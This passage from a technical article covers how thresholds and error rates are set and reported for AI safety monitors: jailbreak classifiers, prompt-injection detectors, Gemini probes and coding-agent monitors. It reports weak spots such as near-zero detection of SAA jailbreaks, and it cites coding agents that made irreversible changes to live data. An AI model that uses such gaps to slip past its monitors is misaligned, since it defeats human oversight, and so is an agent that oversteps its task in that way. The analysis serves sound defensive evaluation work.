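The TPR also rose. When Weng and colleagues averaged the scores from 15 wordings, the models caught 29.7% of unsafe content on UnsafeBench and 40.7% on HoliSafe-Bench. Someone who saw only those figures, each labelled "5% FPR", would conclude that the models worked better on HoliSafe-Bench, without knowing that they also flagged nearly three times as much harmless content there.

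### Conformal risk control

Statisticians have methods that turn a sample of harmless inputs into a threshold with a guarantee. One of them comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Applied to an FPR budget α, it has three steps:

1. Score *n* harmless inputs that nobody used to train the detector.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them the detector would flag. Call this number *k*.
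3. Use the loosest threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than α.

The added 1 stands for the next harmless input, which the method counts in advance as a false alarm. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% budget, the threshold leaves 9 prompts above it, compared with 10 for the plain sample quantile.

This works because a new harmless prompt from the same source as the 1,000 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when they are all ranked by score. The detector flags it only if it lands in the top ten, so the chance of a flag is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This holds no matter how good the detector is or how its scores are distributed, as long as the new prompt is interchangeable with the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

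The guarantee is an average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so any one sample can still give a threshold that is too loose. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% budget, the true FPR exceeds 1% in about 46% of samples, but lower FPRs in the others keep the average within the budget. The method can set a threshold for a 1% budget with only 99 harmless prompts, whereas 299 are needed for 95% confidence that the true FPR is within the budget.

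The same procedure can limit other losses, provided that making the detector more cautious never increases them. For example, an operator could count a wrongly refused emergency message as five false alarms and cap the weighted total. But the combined loss from misses and false alarms doesn't meet this condition, because making the detector more cautious can raise or lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by almost any amount for such losses.

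### Learn Then Test

A second method keeps the FPR within the limit with high probability, not just on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the threshold-setting data. For each one, the hypothesis is that its true FPR is above α.
2. Count the false alarms at each threshold, and calculate the probability of seeing so few if the true FPR were exactly α. This is the p-value.
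3. Certify the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, in a way that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad threshold below a chosen level δ.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the third step has to control for this. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% budget, 100 candidates and a δ of 5%, it would certify only thresholds that flag at most one prompt. A better method starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in order and stops at the first failure. It needs no further correction. A threshold that flags 4 of the 1,000 prompts has a p-value of 2.9% and passes, while one that flags 5 has a p-value of 6.6% and fails. The operator can therefore use the threshold that flags 4 prompts, which matches the result of Tong and colleagues' formula.

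For a single limit on the FPR, Learn Then Test therefore adds little to the older formula, but it can also handle several limits at once and losses that both rise and fall as the threshold increases. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier rejects unfamiliar pictures. The researchers allowed it to reject at most 5% of familiar pictures and required the answers it did give to include the right one 99% of the time. At a δ of 10%, the procedure broke at least one limit in about 10% of random splits of the data, as the theory predicts.

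In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) applied conformal risk control and a close relative of Learn Then Test to programs that check a model's output as the model produces it. They counted an output as flagged if the program raised an alarm at any step, which avoids the problem Gao described, where a small FPR per step adds up to a large one per task. In tests on mathematical solutions and two sets of harmful conversations, both methods kept false alarms within the budget. On the mathematical problems, conformal risk control caught more of the bad outputs because its guarantee is weaker and its threshold is looser.

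### The price of a certificate

When the data can't support a guarantee, Learn Then Test certifies nothing. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often this happens. They used six datasets covering content moderation, agent safety, prompt injection and document filtering to test language-model services and smaller classifiers that return a score between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no question. They set a limit on the false omission rate, the share of passed inputs that are harmful (or, in document filtering, the share of discarded documents that are relevant).

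At the strictest budget, 5%, the method certified a threshold for 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset, and at a budget of 50% it certified one for 36. None of the ten thresholds certified at 5% exceeded the budget on the test data, and across all six budgets 12 of 153 did (7.8%). When the researchers instead chose thresholds that met the budget on the threshold-setting data, with no margin for chance, 108 of 209 exceeded it on the test data (51.7%).

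An operator with enough harmless examples can always get a certificate for an FPR budget, because a high enough threshold always keeps false alarms within the limit, though raising the threshold lowers the TPR. A limit on the false omission rate also requires the detector to separate the two classes well enough, and some of these models didn't. The 21.3% therefore shows how demanding such a limit can be, but it doesn't predict how many detectors could meet an FPR budget.

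### What the guarantees leave out

Both methods assume that new inputs come from the same population as the threshold-setting data, an assumption that failed in the three tests. With 200 Dolly prompts and a 5% budget, the plain quantile leaves 10 prompts above the threshold, conformal risk control leaves 9, and Learn Then Test with a δ of 5% leaves 4. All three thresholds are calculated only from the scores of Dolly prompts, without any data from ToxicChat. Schirmer and colleagues drew their threshold-setting and test examples from the same datasets, so their results confirm the theory but don't test this assumption.

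An operator can correct for new data if only the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose how-to pages make up 10% of the threshold-setting data and 40% of the operator's traffic. The operator can give each how-to page a weight of 4 and every other input a weight of 2/3, then apply conformal risk control to the weighted data. This works if the operator knows the weights and if every kind of input in the traffic also appears in the threshold-setting data. For free text, nobody knows the weights exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them with a classifier trained to tell the old inputs from the new, but leave a full study of that to later work.

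They also limit how far the average FPR can exceed the budget when nobody corrects for the change. The excess is at most a sum of distances between the new input's distribution and those of the threshold-setting examples. With hundreds of examples, even small distances can add up to more than 100%, which makes the limit uninformative.

Setting the threshold on recent traffic from the service is more practical. Tehabsim and colleagues' results support this, since resetting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat brought its false positive rate back to roughly 5% on other ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds set on ToxicChat and applied to WildChat, or the reverse, still missed the budget, but by less than thresholds set on Dolly did.

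### Do these failures favour cost ratios?

A threshold calculated from a cost ratio, rather than a fixed budget, can also be unreliable on new data, because it depends on accurate probabilities, and their accuracy changes with the data. Weng and colleagues calibrated their scores on UnsafeBench. For the best calibrated single wording, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 4.2 percentage points on UnsafeBench's test images and 13.3 points on HoliSafe-Bench. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on those calibrated scores produced an FPR of 19.5% on HoliSafe-Bench, slightly worse than with the uncalibrated scores.

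Messoudi and Mansar's results can also be used to test cost-derived thresholds, although they don't present them that way. One of their rules treated each score as the probability that the input was harmful and passed every input that scored below 5%. This is Elkan's rule for a cost ratio of 19, where missing one harmful input is as bad as 19 false alarms. In 23 of the 34 cases where the rule passed anything, more than 5% of the passed inputs were harmful, so at that ratio the operator would have done better to flag all of them. With OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on a moderation dataset called Aegis, 40.3% of the passed inputs were harmful. Passing 100 such inputs would be as bad as about 766 false alarms, while flagging them all would cause about 60.

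The comparison puts the cost method at some disadvantage, because around half or more of the examples in these datasets are harmful, and a service calibrated for a lower share would give scores that are too low. Elkan's correction for prevalence might have fixed part of the error. But an operator would need labelled examples to check whether it did, just as they would to reset a budget.

A false positive budget is easier to restore than calibrated probabilities, because resetting the threshold requires only a fresh sample of harmless prompts. Recalibrating the probabilities also requires fresh attacks and an estimate of how common attacks are.

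The cost ratio is more useful once the operator has measured the new error rates. On Llama-2, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would let MTK catch all of the SAA prompts instead of 11.4%. A fixed 5% budget rules this out whatever the benefit. In the made-up detector's traffic, the change would add about 22,000 false alarms a day. If 100 of the 1,000 daily attacks were SAA, it would catch about 89 more of them, with roughly 250 added false alarms for each additional attack caught. Whether the change is worth making depends on *r*.

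### Reporting a result at an anchor budget

"70% TPR at 1% FPR" leaves out most of what a reader needs to use the result, starting with the source of the harmless examples that set the threshold. A report should name that source, give the number of examples, and state whether the detector's training or reference data came from the same place. With that information, a reader could have guessed that MTK's Dolly threshold would be too low for real users.

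The second is the realised FPR on separate data that resemble the intended use. If the evaluator doesn't know the use, results on two or three different collections are better than results on one, because the spread gives readers some idea of the FPR to expect on their own traffic. The FPR on harmless material that resembles attacks, such as the security text in *PIDS-Bench*, is worth reporting separately.

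The third is the TPR for each kind of harm, with the number of examples behind it. The frozen probe's 1.0% FPR looked like success until the developer measured the TPR on held-out data. MTK's average TPR of 74.2% on Llama-3 at a 5% budget included one family of prompts, SAA, that it almost never caught. Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt the SAA prompts around 850 different harmful requests, and MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3. A breakdown by subject would show whether the few it caught were the ones that mattered. The labels also need checking, because when the researchers read 40 model answers that an automatic judge had marked harmful, only 3 met their stricter test of whether someone could act on them.

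Finally, every rate needs an interval. For a threshold set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts at a nominal 5% false positive rate, MTK's result on Llama-3 could read as follows:

| Measured on | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 other harmless ToxicChat prompts (FPR) | 3.2% | 2.0% to 5.1% |
| 500 AutoDAN prompts (TPR) | 95.6% | 93.4% to 97.1% |
| 500 SAA prompts (TPR) | 0.2% | 0.0% to 1.1% |
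| 19 prompts from one PAP variant (TPR) | 68.4% | 46% to 85% |

These intervals, like those that Weng and colleagues report, are calculated with the threshold held fixed. For SAA on Llama-2, the same calculation gives a TPR of 11.4% with an interval from 8.9% to 14.5%, although a slightly lower threshold would have caught every prompt. The developer of the prompt-injection project resampled the validation data along with the test data and set the threshold again each time. That method would give a much wider interval for SAA, showing that the 11.4% depends heavily on which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

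## Practice in standing test programmes and deployed safety classifiers

In its public tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores voice recognition systems with a cost function and reports face recognition results at a fixed false positive rate. Companies that run AI safety detectors also use versions of both approaches, but how much outsiders can work out depends on what the companies publish.

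### A cost function for recognizing voices

NIST has tested speaker recognition since 1996. In each trial, a system receives a recording of a known speaker and a second recording, and decides whether the known speaker is talking in the second one. A miss is a failure to recognize the speaker, and a false alarm is a wrong match with someone else. In its plan for the 2010 test, NIST (2010) defines the cost as:

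cost = C_miss × P_target × miss rate + C_FA × (1 − P_target) × FPR

C_miss and C_FA are the costs of the two errors, and P_target is the prevalence. NIST assigns all three and warns that P_target is not the share of true matches in its test data. The 2010 test changed the values:

| Test | C_miss | C_FA | P_target | Points of miss rate that cost as much as one point of FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
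| Earlier tests | 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Core test, 2010 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 999 |

NIST then divides the result by the cost of always giving the same answer, using whichever answer has the lower cost, so a system that scores above 1 is worse than always giving that answer. Suppose one system misses 10% of speakers at an FPR of 1%, and another misses 30% at 0.05%. Under the old values, they score about 0.20 and 0.30, so the first is better. Under the new values, they score about 10 and 0.80, so the second is better, and the first has about ten times the cost of always answering "no".

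*The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) explains that the new values emphasize low false alarm rates, and that the cost-minimizing threshold typically has an FPR between 0.01% and 0.1%. *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition* (Doddington, 2012) says the low false alarm region is the one of interest for intelligence applications. The stated reason for the new values is the false alarm rate, not evidence that a miss was only a tenth as bad as previously thought. NIST seems to have chosen costs to produce the operating points it cared about, so its cost function works much like a false positive budget. Developers may have responded to it, since *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011) describes lower false alarm rates in many of the systems.

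The stricter target required much more data. With 30 false alarms, the measured rate is within about 30% of the true rate with 90% confidence. At an FPR of 0.1%, it takes about 30,000 wrong-speaker trials to produce 30 false alarms, and several categories of the core test had just under that number. After participants asked for more trials, NIST supplied about 300,000 per category where it could, enough to measure an FPR of 0.01% with the same precision.

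NIST also tests how well developers set thresholds. Each system submits a yes-or-no decision along with its score, and NIST compares the cost of those decisions with the lowest cost that any threshold on the same scores could have given. The difference is the extra cost due to a badly placed threshold. The same calculation for Prompt Guard 2 would show how much its default threshold adds to an operator's error costs.

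The plan encourages developers to submit log likelihood ratios as scores, because a buyer can then apply other costs. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is the slope of the buyer's cost line on the ROC plot, which is 9.9 for the old values and 999 for the new ones. For systems that submit such scores, NIST also calculates a measure that doesn't assume any particular application. It penalizes ratios that strongly favour the wrong answer, and a system that provides no information, because it gives every trial a ratio of 1, scores 1.

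NIST kept the same cost formula in its 2016 plan, and other organizers have adopted it. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speech challenge, sets the costs of a miss and a false positive to 1 each and the prevalence to 1%, so a one-point rise in FPR adds as much to the total cost as a 99-point rise in the miss rate.

### A fixed false match rate for recognizing faces

In a face verification test, a system compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Its FPR, called the false match rate, is the share of pairs showing different people that it accepts. Its miss rate, called the false non-match rate, is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects.

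Vendors quote NIST's results as a miss rate at a single false match rate. Neurotechnology reports a miss rate of 3.78% at a false match rate of 0.001% when matching border photographs to lower-quality kiosk images. The best competitor missed 3.34%, and the median was 13.17%. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* gives a miss rate below 0.65% in every demographic group at the same false match rate. The two vendors' results are comparable only if they come from the same photographs.

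NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also plots full curves of miss rates for false match rates from 0.0005% to 10%, so a buyer who needs a different false match rate can find the corresponding miss rate.

The trade magazine GCN (2018) says the face tests are meant to help determine where and how people can best use the technology. It reports that Patrick Grother of NIST said the risk from each error depends on the application, and gave the example of unlocking a phone. A failed match is a nuisance to the phone's owner, while a false match lets a stranger in. A test at a fixed false match rate therefore limits the dangerous error and measures the nuisance. Jailbreak evaluations usually limit how often harmless prompts are flagged, which is the nuisance, and measure how often jailbreaks are missed, which is the dangerous error.

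The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a match. In its tests of searches through large collections of faces, NIST (2019) separates "investigation", which has no threshold, from "identification", which has one. An investigator can look through a list of candidates, so the system doesn't have to reject anyone. For at least 5% of images, the right person often ranks first but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one, so a human has to decide.

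A fixed rate can also serve as a pass mark. NIST's *Ongoing MINEX Evaluation Results*, for an older fingerprint test, lists miss rates at a false match rate of 1%, and a NIST specification required the miss rate to be below 1% too. According to the page, a measured miss rate below 0.954% over 125,000 comparisons of matching fingerprints gives 95% confidence that the true rate meets the limit.

A buyer can apply the fixed-rate results without agreeing with NIST about costs. An airport with 20,000 honest travellers a day could expect Neurotechnology's system to reject about 756 of them and the best competitor's to reject about 668, if its images resembled the test images. Either system would accept about one in 100,000 impostors who used a randomly chosen person's document. But the airport can't tell from these figures whether a looser setting would be better, or whether the gates are worth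 having.

NIST's cost score shows whether a system is worse than always giving the same answer, because any such system scores above 1. It also ranks systems correctly for buyers whose error costs and prevalence match the values NIST used, but it is much less useful to other buyers. Under the 2010 values, a system that misses 30% of speakers at an FPR of 0.05% and one that misses 70% at 0.01% both score about 0.80. A buyer who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the first, but would need both error rates to know that.

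### Weighted errors in Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind sets thresholds with a weighted sum of error rates. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that read the internal activity of a Gemini model to find requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed. The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

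- 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks
- 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks

Google's weights, like those in Youden's J, apply to error rates and not to single errors, so they don't imply that Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. One percentage point of FPR on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of miss rate. This corresponds to a cost ratio (miss to false alarm) of about 10 if 1% of prompts are attacks, 100 if 0.1% are, and 1,000 if 0.01% are.

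Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by how rare attacks are (the paper says "true negatives", presumably by mistake) and partly by how much they want to avoid flagging ordinary prompts. They consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. Both grounds are reasonable, but the weights combine prevalence and cost in one number, so a reader of the Gemini paper can't tell what prevalence or cost ratio Google had in mind. NIST states the two separately, so a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

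The weight of 2 did not affect the thresholds, because the researchers set them using only ordinary prompts and short attacks. They applied the weight later, when they compared finished probes. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, so people who defend computer systems for a living are the most likely to encounter false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but this led to what they call extremely high miss rates, so they raised it to 5. Earlier, they had also sometimes used firm limits on the FPR instead, but found the jumps in the metric confusing. With a limit of 1%, a probe whose FPR rises from 0.99% to 1.01% goes from acceptable to unacceptable, while a weighted sum hardly changes. Like NIST, they seem to have adjusted the numbers until the error rates looked right. They published the results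 for both weights, and the table shows some of them for the selected type of probe.

| Measured on | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |

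Readers therefore have two operating points to choose from. Moving from the stricter to the looser one raises the FPR on ordinary prompts by about 0.5 percentage points and lowers the miss rate on short attacks by about 8, a slope of about 17. If we count only those two kinds of prompt and 0.1% of them are attacks, the looser setting is better for anyone who considers a miss more than about 60 times as bad as a false positive.

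The FPRs are also more informative than most, because the thresholds were set on ordinary prompts that included no coding requests and then tested on ordinary prompts that were all coding requests. The 0.7% is therefore a rate observed on a kind of prompt that was not used to set the thresholds.

### Anthropic's budgets and production flag rates

Anthropic's published figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. The prototype in Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*, had thresholds that put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. For a later version that guarded against requests about chemical weapons, the researchers tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. They kept the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

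- at most 0.5 percentage points of added false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% false positives on single WildChat prompts
- at most 5 percentage points of added false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

This is the Neyman–Pearson rule with three budgets instead of one. The guarded system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

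The successor system from January 2026 flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month of shadow deployment, in which its classifiers scored the traffic without acting on it. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds, training data or subject matter.

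The flag rate on production traffic includes correct flags as well as false positives, so it differs from the FPR. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce 500 flags. All 500 could be false alarms, or 400 could be real attacks. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the FPR can't be much above 0.05%. Precision can't be estimated from the flag rate alone, because that requires checking a sample of the flagged exchanges.

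Their 0.1% budget on WildChat is closer to a false positive rate, because WildChat serves as a proxy for ordinary harmless use. Two systems with thresholds set this way flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both rates were under the budget, but by different margins, so even carefully chosen public data only roughly predicted the flag rate in production.

The main measure of detection is how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 queries against the newest system (0.005 per thousand). These counts are too small to establish that the newest system is harder to break. If the two were equally hard, there would still be about a 15% chance of one or no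 successes against the newest system. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the two tests.

This measure suits the threat Anthropic is worried about, because someone trying to build a weapon needs many good answers. But it isn't a true positive rate, and Anthropic reports it at only one operating point for each system. Readers can't work out how many attacks the newest system would stop at a flag rate of 0.2%, or how many more would succeed at 0.01%. Without at least one other point on the curve, outsiders can't tell what cost ratio would justify the threshold, or whether a service with different stakes should copy it.

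### Recall at a fixed FPR beside the AUROC

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a page in the documentation for its Guardrails toolkit, reports results at more points on the curve. The tool uses a language model to check whether an AI agent's actions match what the user wanted, and the model returns a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI tested six models on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained a problem, and reports the AUROC, the precision at three levels of recall, and the recall at an FPR of 1%.

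The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, has an AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 98.6% at that FPR. GPT-4.1 nano has an AUROC of 0.943 but a recall of zero at the same FPR. The precision figures help to explain the zero, because readers can convert them to FPRs using the fact that there were 500 examples of each kind.

| GPT-4.1 nano: recall | Published precision | FPR that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.2% | about 1.5% |
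| 90% | 84.5% | about 17% |
| 95% | 69.5% | about 42% |

An FPR of 1% allows five false alarms among 500 harmless examples. The model probably gave its highest confidence score to about seven of them, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would exceed that budget. At an FPR of 1.5%, the model catches 80% of the problems. Reporting only the AUROC would make this model look better than it is, while reporting only its recall at a 1% FPR would make it look useless.

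The published precision doesn't carry over to real traffic. GPT-4.1 mini has a precision of 100% at a recall of 95%, so it raised no false alarms at that threshold. But the test included only 500 harmless examples, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If one action in 1,000 were a real problem, precision could then be as low as 14%.

The documentation's sample configuration sets the confidence threshold at 0.7, but the benchmark table doesn't report recall or FPR at that threshold. Developers who copy the sample therefore can't find its error rates in the table.

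### Severity scores that leave the threshold to the user

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) argues for giving users a severity score and letting them choose the threshold, and it does not recommend one itself. Apollo, an AI safety research organization, had 16 language models read 2,904 records of coding agents at work and rate the worst thing the agent did in each from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible). When a monitor answers only yes or no, its maker has already chosen the threshold. With a severity score, a cautious company can review everything rated 4 or more, and a less cautious one can review only what is rated 8 or more.

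These scores measure how bad an event was, whereas most scores in safety detectors measure how likely it is that something bad happened. Severity scores help when some misses do more harm than others, because a leaked password no longer counts the same as an untidy file. Probabilities are still needed, because when it is unclear whether an agent deleted a database, the judge's single score has to reflect both how harmful the deletion would be and how likely it is to have happened.

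The same threshold also flags different records depending on the judge. In one record, an agent saved a website token that is public by design, a minor fault that Apollo's reference process rated 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 3 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another, an agent fixing a bug ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference rating was 8, and the three judges, in the same order, gave it 6, 5 and 7. A user who reviews everything rated 7 or more would see both records with GPT-5.5 as the judge and neither with the other two. Because GPT-5.5 gave both records the same rating, no threshold on its ratings would separate them.

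Apollo Research distinguishes between reading the 50 highest-scoring records and reviewing every record that scores above 8. The first is a fixed review budget and needs only a good ranking, but the second needs accurate scores. The best combination of three judges differed from the reference ratings by 0.82 points on average. Language models also produced the reference ratings, though Apollo's staff checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with 99. Only 45 records had a reference rating of 10, so the evidence is most limited for the worst cases.

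The published results are correlations and average errors, not recall or FPR at each threshold. Apollo plans to publish results for yes-or-no decisions later. Until then, users can choose any threshold but can't look up what it would catch or how many harmless sessions it would flag. To find out, they would have to score a sample of their own sessions with their intended judge and check the ones near the threshold by hand.
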